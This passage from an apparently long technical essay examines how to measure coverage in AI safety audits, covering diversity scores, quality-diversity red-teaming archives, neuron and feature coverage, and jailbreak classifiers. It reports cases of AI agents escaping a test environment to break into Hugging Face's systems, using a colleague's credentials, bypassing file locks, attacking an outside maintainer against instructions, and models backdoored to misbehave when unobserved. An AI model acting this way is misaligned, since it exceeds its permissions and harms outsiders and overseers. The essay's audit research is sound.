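where the λi are the eigenvalues of K/n and any that are zero add nothing. Eigenvalues are numbers that summarize the structure of a matrix. Here they are never negative and add up to 1, so the formula can treat them like the shares of different species. A group of identical transcripts that has nothing in common with the rest contributes one eigenvalue, equal to its share of the total.

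| Four transcripts | Eigenvalues | Vendi score | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two identical pairs with nothing in common | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| All unrelated | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 | 1 |

For the two identical pairs, the sum is −2 × (1/2 × ln 1/2) = ln 2, so the Vendi score is exp(ln 2) = 2. In the example with 100 transcripts, the audit with two repeated conversations also scores 2, while the audit with 100 different conversations scores about 19.

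The calculation gets slow for large audits. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), finding the eigenvalues takes time proportional to n³, so twice as many transcripts take about eight times as long.

A Vendi score doesn't measure coverage, because its maximum is the number of transcripts rather than the number of possible behaviors. A score of 40 from 100 transcripts shows that the transcripts are fairly varied, but not which behaviors are missing. The score can also fall as an audit gets more thorough. For example, four unrelated transcripts have a score of 4. If an auditor repeats the first conversation four more times to see how often the target misbehaves in it, and the new transcripts are identical to the first, the score drops to 2.9. An auditor who repeats conversations to catch rare misconduct would therefore score badly.

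*Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) adds a quality score for each item. For this score, an auditor could use the judge's rating of how realistic a conversation was, but not its rating of how badly the target behaved, so that nonsense would not count as variety.

### Different words, same behavior

The Vendi score depends on how the auditor measures similarity. Suppose four users ask the target to delete a security log: a banker, a teenager, a pirate and someone writing in French. The target reads the log and declines each time. If each pair of conversation texts has a similarity of 0.2, the score is 3.8, close to the maximum of 4. If the auditor instead compares the sequences of tool calls, which are the same in all four conversations, the score is 1.

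The opposite error is more dangerous. Two long transcripts could match almost word for word, except that the target archives the log at the end of one and deletes it at the end of the other. With a text similarity of 0.98, the Vendi score is 1.06, so the second transcript seems to add almost nothing. Comparing their final actions instead would give a score of 2.

A search that rewards variety in the text would therefore keep the pirate and might discard the deletion. Comparing tool calls avoids both errors here, but it fails when the misconduct is in what the target says, because a target that lies to its user may call the same tools as one that tells the truth. An auditor could have a model summarize what the target did in each conversation and compare the summaries, though the result would depend on what that model includes in them.

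### An archive with one case per cell

A measure of novelty can also guide an audit while it runs. In a novelty search like AFL's, the auditing agent would keep conversations that produce new behavior and make variants of them.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, combines novelty with quality. It divides the possible cases into the cells of a grid and keeps the best case found so far in each. *DéjàQ* (2026), which uses it to evolve training questions for language models, sets out the steps:

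1. Place some starting cases in their cells.
2. Pick a case from the archive and change it.
3. Work out which cell the new case belongs to, and score it.
4. If the cell is empty or the new case scores higher than the one there, put the new case in the cell. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In an audit, a case could be a scenario, and its score could be the judge's rating of the misconduct it produced. The archive below is an invented example that uses two axes from a scenario taxonomy.

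| | No pressure | Deadline | Threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Sabotage | 1 | empty | 3 |
| Disabling oversight | 1 | 2 | empty |

Suppose the auditor takes the case that scored 6 and rewrites it so that the target can sabotage its task before the deadline. The judge gives the new case a 2. A search that selected only for severity would discard it, but MAP-Elites keeps it because its cell was empty, and later changes may turn it into a case that scores higher. If another variant tests deception under a deadline again and scores 5, MAP-Elites discards it because that cell already holds the case that scored 6.

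Adding a fitness score to novelty search gave AFL no advantage on average, but that score measured how much code an input ran. In an audit, a judge's rating is at least about the behavior the auditor is looking for.

Samvelyan and colleagues applied MAP-Elites to the safety testing of language models in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024). Their archive sorts prompts by kind of risk and style of attack. The archive addresses a common problem. A search that rewards only harmfulness keeps returning to one effective family of attacks, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

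Several later systems build on this idea. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) aims to generate a diverse set of attackers. *T-MAP* (2026) extends the search to agents that use tools, where the harm comes from a sequence of tool calls rather than a piece of text. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves general strategies instead of the wording of prompts, and labels each cell by strategy and encoding. The search space is smaller, but people can read the archive to see what kinds of weakness it contains.

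*Incremental Speciation* groups prompts into species by how compatible their texts are, so it needs no fixed grid with axes chosen in advance. But grouping by text might put the pirate and the banker in different species.

The grids in *Rainbow Teaming*, *T-MAP* and *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* all describe the attack, whereas an edge in AFL describes what the program did, whatever the input looked like. T-MAP defines the target's trajectory as its reasoning, its actions and their results, but the axes of its archive are risk category and attack style. The closest analogue of AFL's edge map would define cells by the trajectory, for instance by which tool the target called last and whether it checked with the user first. Two very different requests that led to the same actions would then compete for one cell, and an unfamiliar sequence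 of actions would fill a new one.

### What a nearly full archive can hide

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) examines what the share of filled cells can guarantee, since auditors could easily read that share as a measure of safety. The paper tests process reward models, which score each step of another model's reasoning. An attack succeeds if it makes a correct solution wrong and raises its score.

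They separate the share of cells that the search has visited from the share in which it found a successful attack. Of these two, only the share visited can grow when the model has no weaknesses, so it resembles code coverage. They also define a third share, the cells where someone has established an upper limit on how bad any remaining attack can be. Finding and fixing one attack in a cell doesn't establish that limit.

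To see how coverage relates to the worst remaining problem, Shihab and Afrin built an artificial grid of 576 cells and gave each a known severity between 0 and 1. Whenever the search reached a cell, they reduced its severity to 0.017 to simulate a complete fix.

| Cases tried | Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
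| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not improve the worst case. Even at 96%, the worst remaining cell was more than half as severe as the worst cell at the start. Shihab and Afrin prove that no formula based only on the share of covered cells can guarantee an improvement in the worst case, because a single missed cell may be the worst.

Coverage does limit the average severity. At 96% coverage, the average can be at most 0.96 × 0.017 + 0.04 × 0.62, or about 0.04. A nearly full archive could therefore support a claim about typical behavior, provided that the covered cells are safe throughout. It is much weaker evidence about rare and serious misconduct, which many audits are meant to find.

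A guarantee about the worst case needs a measure of distance between cases:

```
worst severity ≤ ε + L × r
```

Here ε is the worst severity among the tested cases, r is the greatest distance from any possible case to the nearest tested one, and L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. If ε is 0.02, r is 0.1 and L is 2, then no possible case has a severity above 0.02 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.22. But an auditor has no obvious way to find L or r for conversations. A small change in a request can make a target act unsafely instead of asking for confirmation, which suggests that L may be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

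The artificial grid is also simpler than a real one because each cell has a single severity. For real reward models, Shihab and Afrin used a 25-cell grid of five kinds of edit at five sizes. They warn that two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in meaning, and that new kinds of edit may fall outside the grid.

The search still found a real weakness in one model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Adding plausible but empty checking steps to a wrong solution could fool it. The researchers found 44 successful attacks when they averaged the model's scores over all the steps, but only one when they used the lowest step score. Extra steps with high scores can raise the average but not the minimum.

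Shihab and Afrin then trained the model on the attacks in the archive, and the rate of successful attacks fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. They attribute the improvement to training on attacks rather than to the diversity of the archive, which made no clear difference here.

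## Coverage of a model's internal activations

Transcripts and tool calls record a target's inputs and outputs. Between the two, a language model computes a long series of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text it reads or writes. Activations may differ between a lie and an honest answer even when the tool calls are the same. Internal measures also seem to solve the denominator problem, because a neural network has a fixed number of units, called neurons, all listed in the model's files, so nobody has to come up with the list.

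### Counting neurons

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes on one number, its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold T on at least one test:

```
neuron coverage = neurons that exceed T on some test / all neurons
```

Take an invented network with two inputs, u and v, and three neurons that turn negative sums into zero:

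```
h1 = max(0, u - v)
h2 = max(0, v - u)
h3 = max(0, u + v - 1)
```

| Test (u, v) | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0, the first two tests give 100% coverage, but with a threshold of 0.5, all three tests together cover only h1 and h3, or 67%. Nothing in the network determines which threshold is right.

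A neuron below the threshold is also unlike an unexecuted line of code, which contributes nothing to the output. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* that such a neuron can still affect the prediction. In the table, h2 passes its 0.1 on to the next layer even when the threshold is 0.5.

Neuron coverage comes from *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which tested image classifiers and other networks. It used disagreement as its oracle, because if several networks trained for the same job give different answers to one input, at least one of them is wrong. DeepXplore searched for inputs that caused disagreement and also activated new neurons, on the theory that higher coverage meant exploring more of what the network could do.

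Neuron coverage is very easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which about 25 random inputs reached close to 100% coverage, and adds that a model can still fail in unusual cases after that point.

### Ranges and distances

*DeepGauge* (2018) uses finer units. It runs the training data through the network to find each neuron's lowest and highest activation, then divides that range into k sections. Its main measure is the share of sections that the tests reach. If each neuron in the toy network ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, there are 12 sections. The three tests reach two sections of h1, one of h2 and two of h3, so coverage is 5/12, or 42%.

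Two related measures count activations outside the training range. Boundary coverage counts those above the maximum or below the minimum, and strong activation coverage counts only those above the maximum. If h1 had never gone above 0.6 in training, the first test's 0.7 would count under both.

Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, uses the activations of many neurons together to measure how far an input is from the training data. To compute coverage, the tester sets an upper limit on this distance, divides the range below it into equal buckets, and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test. Suppose three tests have distances of 1, 3 and 7. With five buckets and a limit of 10, they fill three buckets, for 60% coverage. With a limit of 20, they fill only two, for 40%.

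*NPC* (2022) proposes a measure based on paths through the network, and points out that a measure that is too coarse misses some of the network's decision logic, while one that is too fine needs a huge number of inputs. Fuzzer developers face the same trade-off, but they can settle it by counting crashes.

### The dispute over image classifiers

In 2019 and 2020, several papers questioned whether any of these measures were related to faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argued that adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network changes its answer, exist almost everywhere in the finely divided space of activations. If so, a coverage-guided search may find many of them mainly because of how it alters inputs, rather than because it increases coverage.

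Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by modifying existing attack algorithms to reward activating more neurons. According to *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), they found that pursuing coverage could produce less natural inputs, and that coverage could even correlate negatively with fault detection. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) studied whether coverage correlates with the network's quality. According to the same 2026 paper, this line of work found that higher coverage does not always correlate with better quality, and that coverage is often less effective than ordinary adversarial methods.

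Gay and colleagues found something similar for code, where suites generated to raise coverage sometimes detected fewer mutants than random ones.

Yuan and colleagues accepted much of the criticism but blamed the choice of unit. Neurons in a layer work together, they argued, so a measure should describe how the activations of a whole layer are distributed. Their alternative, Neural Coverage (NLC), uses covariance, which is large when two neurons tend to rise and fall together. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, a measure of how widely its activations spread. For a layer of m neurons,

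```
NLC of the layer = (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all i and j) / m²
```

and the score for the network is the sum over its layers. There is no threshold to choose. Yuan and colleagues reported that NLC correlated with the diversity of test sets and their ability to reveal faults, and that using it to guide mutation exposed more varied errors.

Kim and colleagues reply that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. (Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, also developed surprise adequacy, a competing measure.) Their simplest example has one neuron and two tests, with activations of 10 and −10. The variance is 100. Adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original tests.

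To fix this, Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any input that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the 5 and −5 come first, the score goes from 25 to 62.5, and if they come last, it stays at 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.84% to 10.42% of the highest, depending on the network and the images. They also found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every case, so the sum over layers mostly measured that layer.

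NLC has no maximum either, so it can't be expressed as a percentage or used to decide when to stop testing. That matters less when NLC is used to guide mutation, and Kim and colleagues describe that part of Yuan's study as properly designed. They object to the part that used NLC to judge test sets. Yuan and colleagues had decided in advance which sets should score higher, for example that a set of adversarial images should outscore the ordinary test set. But Kim and colleagues observe that one test that reveals a fault usually covers less than a full suite that reveals none.

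### Errors and noise in language models

Most of this work was on images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models:

- neuron coverage, with three thresholds
- DeepGauge's section coverage, with 10, 50 and 100 sections per neuron
- boundary coverage
- strong activation coverage
- NLC
- the version of NLC that ignores inputs that lower the score
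- causal coverage, the share of connections between neurons that the tests show to carry an influence

There are 11 settings in total. The main results are for BERT (110 million parameters, released in 2018), T5 (220 million, 2019) and Llama 2 (7 billion, 2023). Four of the six tasks were classification: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of reviews, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarization.

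Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to errors. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 altered copies that it got wrong. Earlier studies had run similar tests and treated the rise in coverage as evidence for the measure. But any 5,000 new texts might raise coverage, so Ren and colleagues also tried 5,000 copies with similar alterations that did not change the model's answer. In one of their examples, changing "How" to "Htow" leaves the answer unchanged, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flips it.

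The table gives the rise in coverage, in percentage points, for models that write text one word after another, the design that chatbots use.

| Measure | Rise from noisy texts | Rise from texts that cause errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Section coverage, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
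| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Almost all of the increase in coverage comes from the texts being new. Ren and colleagues report that errors add 0.32% across all models and settings, though they give 0.28% elsewhere, and the averages in their results table work out to about 0.23 percentage points. The discrepancy makes no practical difference. Many of the extra rises are still statistically significant, and neuron coverage with a high threshold rose twice as much for errors.

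This undermines the older evidence that coverage reveals errors. It is less damaging to coverage as a measure of test adequacy, because nobody expects a failing test to cover more code than a passing one. Ren and colleagues did not run the more relevant experiment, which is to draw many test sets of the same size and check whether those with higher coverage expose more errors, as researchers have done for code.

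### Tracking variety

Ren and colleagues had better results when they tested whether the measures reflect variety. They compared the 5,000 original texts with two sets made by slightly rewording a small sample of them over and over, one the same size as the original set and one larger. They assumed a good measure should rank the originals first, the larger reworded set second and the smaller one last. This ranking held in 26 of 33 cases in classification (11 settings on each of three models) and in 18 of 22 in translation and summarization.

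Most of the failures came from the two versions of NLC, or from low thresholds at which coverage was too high to show a difference. For example, BERT's neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 was 100% for all three sets. At 0.75, it was 83% for the originals, 75% for the larger reworded set and 66% for the smaller one.

Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption behind this test, which Ren and colleagues took from Yuan's study. Slightly altered copies of an image may produce quite different activations in a network even if they look alike to a person. Kim and colleagues took only 100 images from a standard set of 10,000 small images and made enough noisy copies to build a set of the same size. Its average pattern of activations was very close to that of the original set. But a set built from 100 images may match the average of all 10,000 and still omit the few that a network gets wrong, because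 rare cases can have little effect on an average.

In the other variety test, Ren and colleagues compared three sets of texts: 2,500 from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. The rise from 2,500 to 5,000 texts is nearly automatic, since adding texts to a set can't lower most of these measures. But two categories also covered more than one at the same size, which the number of texts can't explain.

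An auditor could learn that with much less work by sorting the scenarios by topic. Internal coverage would be worth measuring only if it detected differences that labels and text comparisons miss, and neither test of variety was designed to show whether it does.

### Guiding the search

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search, in a loop much like AFL's. They began with 1,000 texts and changed them with synonyms, different tenses and repetition. If a changed text raised coverage without causing an error, the program kept it and changed it again. Each method produced 10,000 texts.

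| Guidance | Texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain as 4.56%, but its introduction gives it as 3.35%. The table supports the first figure if we read it as percentage points, because the share rose from 15.89% to 20.45%. That is 29% more errors than random changes found. No result in the paper matches the 3.35% figure.

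The gain from neuron coverage alone is 15 texts, and chance could easily produce a difference of 50 between two runs of this size. The combined gain is too large to attribute to chance. But the comparison holds the number of texts constant, whereas fuzzing studies hold the time constant. At the random method's success rate, it would take about 2,870 more random texts to find the 456 additional errors. Guidance therefore saves time only if it takes less time than making and testing those texts. Ren and colleagues report about 265 seconds for the combined method but don't report a time for random changes, so the two methods can't be compared on time.

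The count also gives every error equal weight. Fifty errors caused by the same synonym would add 50 to the total, whereas a fuzzing study would count them as one bug.

The results were similar from the smallest model to the largest, which is mildly encouraging, but the largest has only 7 billion parameters and the newest dates from 2023. The task is a bigger limitation. Mislabeling a news story after a typo is very different from sabotaging a project over 30 turns, and audit tasks rarely have one correct answer that a script can check.

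### Telling jailbreaks from ordinary prompts

*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied something closer to misconduct: jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get help that a model would normally refuse. The study measured coverage on four models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters, starting with 1,500 ordinary prompts and adding 500 of another kind. The figures below are average increases in neuron coverage, relative to the starting level, in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text.

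| 500 prompts added | Increase in neuron coverage |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary prompts | 3.2% |
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | 6.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 15.2% |

Set size does not explain the result in the last row. When Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 of the ordinary prompts with jailbreaks, coverage still rose by about 11%, but it fell by 4% when they used paraphrases instead. In the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, adding jailbreaks raised coverage by only 3%.

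Some other measures did badly. One recorded the most active neuron in each layer and counted the distinct patterns. On the largest model, 1,500 ordinary prompts produced 1,498 patterns. Nearly every prompt, including paraphrases, counted as new, so the measure did little more than count prompts.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the number of active neurons in each block of layers. On three of the models, it distinguished ordinary prompts from jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 93.61%, compared with less than 50% for a common filter that looks for improbable text. The classifier also did fairly well on jailbreaks from sources it had not trained on, though on the 12-billion-parameter model it misclassified 18% of the questions in one ordinary set as jailbreaks.

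None of this shows that coverage measures how thorough a set of tests is. The classifier sorts a single prompt into one of two known kinds, and it needs thousands of labeled examples of both. Thoroughness depends on what the whole set of tests has left out. An audit could include 500 jailbreaks and produce the 15% rise without ever testing how the target behaves under a deadline with nobody watching.

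The labels also describe the prompt and not the response. Zhou and colleagues assigned them according to which dataset a prompt came from, so the classifier can be right whether or not the target complied. The activations also differed in the two models, out of four, that had no safety training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates and instructions in the jailbreaks may be part of the reason. If so, harmless prompts in an equally odd format might raise coverage just as much. The study had no such control, whereas noisy texts served as one in the study by Ren and colleagues. Prompt length might also separate the two kinds of prompt quite well, but it would be a poor measure of an audit's coverage.

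In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues used coverage to guide a search for jailbreaks. They had GPT-4 rewrite jailbreaks over five rounds, and after each round they continued from the version that raised coverage most. They report 32 successful prompts in the fifth round, against 12 when they continued from a random version. They call this a preliminary exploration, and it involved one model and 250 prompts per method. Still, of the results in this section, it comes closest to what an auditor would want from coverage feedback, because the coverage-guided search produced more successful jailbreaks.

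### Access and computing cost

An auditor who can only exchange messages with a target can't compute any of these measures, so Ren and colleagues had to use open models. A developer can examine its own model, but an outside auditor of a closed model would need special access or have to accept the developer's figure without being able to check it.

An auditor with access to a model's activations needs little storage for plain neuron coverage, which takes one yes-or-no entry per neuron. The alternatives need much more. NLC stores a number for every pair of neurons in a layer, or about 16.8 million numbers for a layer of 4,096 neurons, and doubling the layer's width quadruples that count. A combinatorial measure that recorded every on-off pattern of every group of three neurons in that layer would have about 92 billion entries. Zhou and colleagues used 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states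 for 8,000 prompts, or about 650 megabytes per prompt.

Measures that depend on the training data are the hardest to scale. DeepGauge requires each neuron's range over that data, and surprise adequacy requires the neurons' activations on it. Zhou and colleagues ruled out both for large models because they would take too long. Ren and colleagues used DeepGauge's measures, but on models with much smaller training sets for each task. Better programming can reduce some of the other computing time. Yuan and colleagues calculated existing measures more than 100 times faster by rewriting them as operations on whole tables of numbers.

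In a language model, each neuron has a separate activation for every token, the word or part of a word that the model processes at one step. Measuring coverage over a long conversation therefore requires choosing how to combine these activations, which wasn't necessary for image classifiers. Ren and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a text. That suits a 20-word sentence, but in an audit it could hide a brief activation that matters. If a neuron's activation is 5 on one token and 0 on the other 999, the average is 0.005, below any of the thresholds they used. Taking the maximum would preserve the brief activation, but over thousands of tokens almost every neuron would probably exceed a low threshold at some point.

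Zhou and colleagues measured activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This saves computing but leaves out everything the target does, which is mostly what an audit examines. In the larger models, the difference between jailbreaks and paraphrases shrank as the response went on.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Neurons may simply be the wrong units. Many of them respond to several unrelated things, and a single concept is often spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts. It learns a long list of features, each of which is a direction in the space of activations, and describes every set of activations as a combination of a few of them:

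```
f  = max(0, W x + b)
x' = V f + c
loss = |x - x'|² + λ × (sum of f)
```

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, f holds the strength of each feature, and x' is the reconstruction of x from the features. Training adjusts W, V, b and c. The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes using many features at once. Researchers train the autoencoder on the activations from a large amount of text. To work out what a feature represents, they read the passages that activate it most, or have a model read them.

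A model with two neurons shows why features might be better units than neurons. Suppose it represents legal language as activations of (1, 0), medical language as (0, 1) and threats as (0.6, 0.8). An audit that contains only threats activates both neurons above 0.5, so its neuron coverage is 100%. With an autoencoder that has one feature for each concept, the same audit activates one feature of three, so its feature coverage is 33%. The autoencoder's sparsity penalty favors giving threats their own feature, because the penalty for a threat is then 1, compared with 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 if the threat is represented as a mixture of the legal and medical features.

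Features also tend to have readable labels, which can help an auditor decide what to test next. If no conversation has activated a feature that seems to represent being replaced by another system, the auditor can write a scenario in which the model is about to be replaced. The auditor couldn't work out what scenario to write from knowing only that neuron 2,117 in layer 14 never exceeded 0.5.

However, the denominator is the length of the feature list, which the developer of the autoencoder chooses before training, along with λ, the layer and the text. A longer list often splits one feature into several, so a feature for deadlines might become separate features for work, school and tax deadlines. If an audit activates 12,000 of 16,000 features, its coverage is 75%. With a list of 64,000, the same conversations might activate 24,000, and coverage would be 37.5%. Two autoencoders that differ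 only in their random starting numbers can also learn somewhat different features.

The list is incomplete as well. The reconstruction is never perfect, and no feature represents what it loses. Concepts that are rare in the training text may not get a feature, which is a serious gap if the misconduct an auditor cares about is rare. Some features never activate on any input, like dead code, and they are hard to distinguish from features that activate only on unusual inputs.

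Even a well-chosen feature can be active without the behavior it was chosen to detect. A feature for deception may respond when the target deceives someone, but also when the user mentions a lie or the target reads a novel. Counting only the tokens that the target writes would remove some of these unwanted cases, but the feature might still activate when the target writes about honesty. If misconduct depends on several features at once, covering each one separately doesn't show that the combination was covered, and a list of 16,000 features has about 128 million possible pairs.

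Most features would be irrelevant to an audit. A model needs some for French grammar and for closing brackets in code, for example, and an auditor trying to raise the percentage of features covered would spend much of the time on features like these. Selecting the relevant ones requires the human judgment that internal measures seemed to avoid.

No published study appears to have tested feature coverage on behavioral audits, so the case for it rests on the properties of features rather than on evidence that it helps find misconduct. The most promising uses seem to be those that don't require calculating a percentage. An auditing agent could keep conversations that activate a relevant feature for the first time, as AFL keeps files that reach a new edge. An auditor could also read through the relevant features that no conversation has activated, as a programmer reads a list of uncovered lines.

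## Which objections carry over to audits, and how to test a coverage measure

Most weaknesses of code coverage also affect audits, and several get worse there. But auditors are better off than programmers in a few respects.

### More conversations find more

Larger test suites tend to have higher coverage and also detect more faults, which makes it hard to tell what coverage contributes. In software testing, one reply is that the number of tests has no effect by itself, since copying every test in a suite detects nothing new. Audits differ because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. A target can behave well in a scenario nine times and badly the tenth, so repeating every conversation can reveal new misconduct without adding scenario coverage.

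*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of runs can matter. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper identifies four kinds of misconduct behind the incident and recreates each situation with publicly available models. In one of these recreations, the model GLM 5.2 left stray files on shared storage in 7 of 64 runs of the same task.

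They also gave a Petri-based auditor short descriptions of the four behaviors and had it invent its own scenarios. These scenarios eventually produced all four behaviors. The rarest, in which an agent asks other agents for help, needed so many more audits that it accounted for most of the total cost. A smaller audit with the same coverage could easily have missed it.

With a fixed budget, an auditor has to choose between trying more scenarios and repeating the ones already tried. Suppose there are 40 possible scenarios, the target misbehaves in only one of them, and the auditor can run 40 conversations. The table shows the chance of seeing the misconduct at least once.

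| How often the target misbehaves in that scenario | 40 scenarios, once each | 8 random scenarios, five times each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 17% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Wide coverage helps a lot when the misconduct is frequent in the right scenario, but it makes almost no difference when the misconduct is rare even there. In that case, only running more conversations helps. When Anthropic compared models with Petri 2.0, it ran each of the 181 seeds once with each of two auditors. Two conversations per seed are unlikely to catch misconduct that is rare within a seed.

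Auditors can at least control for this problem more easily than programmers can. They can give every audit the same number of tokens or turns, much as fuzzing researchers give every fuzzer the same number of hours. Matching only the number of conversations isn't enough, because a conversation can last three turns or sixty.

### Presenting a situation without triggering the behavior

Fuzzers often run faulty code without triggering the bug in it. An audit can also fail earlier, before the target reaches the situation being tested. For example, some of Petri's targets never faced the choice described in the seed.

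The same thing happened in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026). Lim and Neo took 100 real sessions in which a programmer worked with a coding agent, cut each one partway through, and had an auditor continue it with a different model as the target. In one seed, the target has to submit some code, the server rejects its login, and a colleague's valid login is in a nearby file. Each of the three targets used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 runs. But in some of the other runs, the target never ran a command that would have revealed the login, so those runs aren't evidence of restraint.

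*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ran 16 scenarios 20 times each and excluded any audit in which the target never reached the decision point, the set-up was invalid, or the transcript lacked evidence of what happened. These exclusions make the coverage figure lower but more accurate.

Even when the target faces the choice, a small detail can decide what it does. In another of Lim and Neo's seeds, the target has to edit a locked file. The targets tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. When the researchers added a project rule against changing read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped trying altogether, while Kimi K3 still tried in 13 runs. If a scenario list had one entry for locked files, either version would cover it, even though two of the targets behaved almost oppositely in the two versions.

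The form of a test can matter as much as its topic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. The researchers replayed the situation in a simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider.

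As they added more, the model became more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking, including in every run with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An auditor who only asked the model questions about this topic could have concluded that it was safe.

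### Behaviors that nobody listed

Scenario coverage can't show that an auditor forgot a scenario, just as code coverage can't show that a programmer forgot to write a check. Slocum and colleagues note that standard alignment tests don't measure most of the behaviors behind the Hugging Face incident, and that safety researchers had not singled them out as especially worrying. An audit that covered every scenario on the usual lists could have missed these behaviors.

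In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) produced this problem deliberately. They trained five small models to misbehave when the system message suggests that nobody will review the answer. One, for example, stops warning users about obvious dangers. They then tried ten standard attacks for drawing out hidden behavior, with 100 answers per attack from each model. The five models showed their hidden behaviors no more often than control models that didn't have them.

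Further training did separate the models. Kane and colleagues trained each one on overt examples of the suspected behavior, but allowed only a small share of its parameters to change. The models that already had the behavior learned to show it in all situations faster than the controls did. An auditor using this method doesn't have to guess which situation triggers the behavior, but must still think of the behavior to write the examples. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

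A unit test usually checks for the result its programmer had in mind, but Petri's judge by default scores every transcript on all of its dimensions, including one for bizarre behavior that nobody prompted. A conversation about one kind of misconduct can therefore expose another. This weakens the objection for audits when the misconduct turns up in many situations, but the objection holds in full when the misconduct has a narrow trigger, such as a missing human reviewer.

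### Judges that miss misconduct

A scenario counts as covered whether or not the judge can recognize misconduct in it. This problem is more serious in audits than in fuzzing, where crashes are easy to detect, and reading more carefully may not solve it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that after 90 minutes, human auditors had still missed 73.5% of the sabotage mechanisms they could have found.

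Judges do better with narrow questions about visible actions. Lim and Neo had a person judge 30 cases without seeing their judge's verdicts. On the seeds about the colleague's login and the locked file, the person could decide 18 of the 20 cases and agreed with the judge on all 18. A third seed tests whether the target edits files when the user has only asked questions, and the person and the judge agreed on 7 of its 10 cases. In the three disputed cases, the target had changed only comments or documentation. The person didn't count those edits as violations, although they were violations under the written rule.

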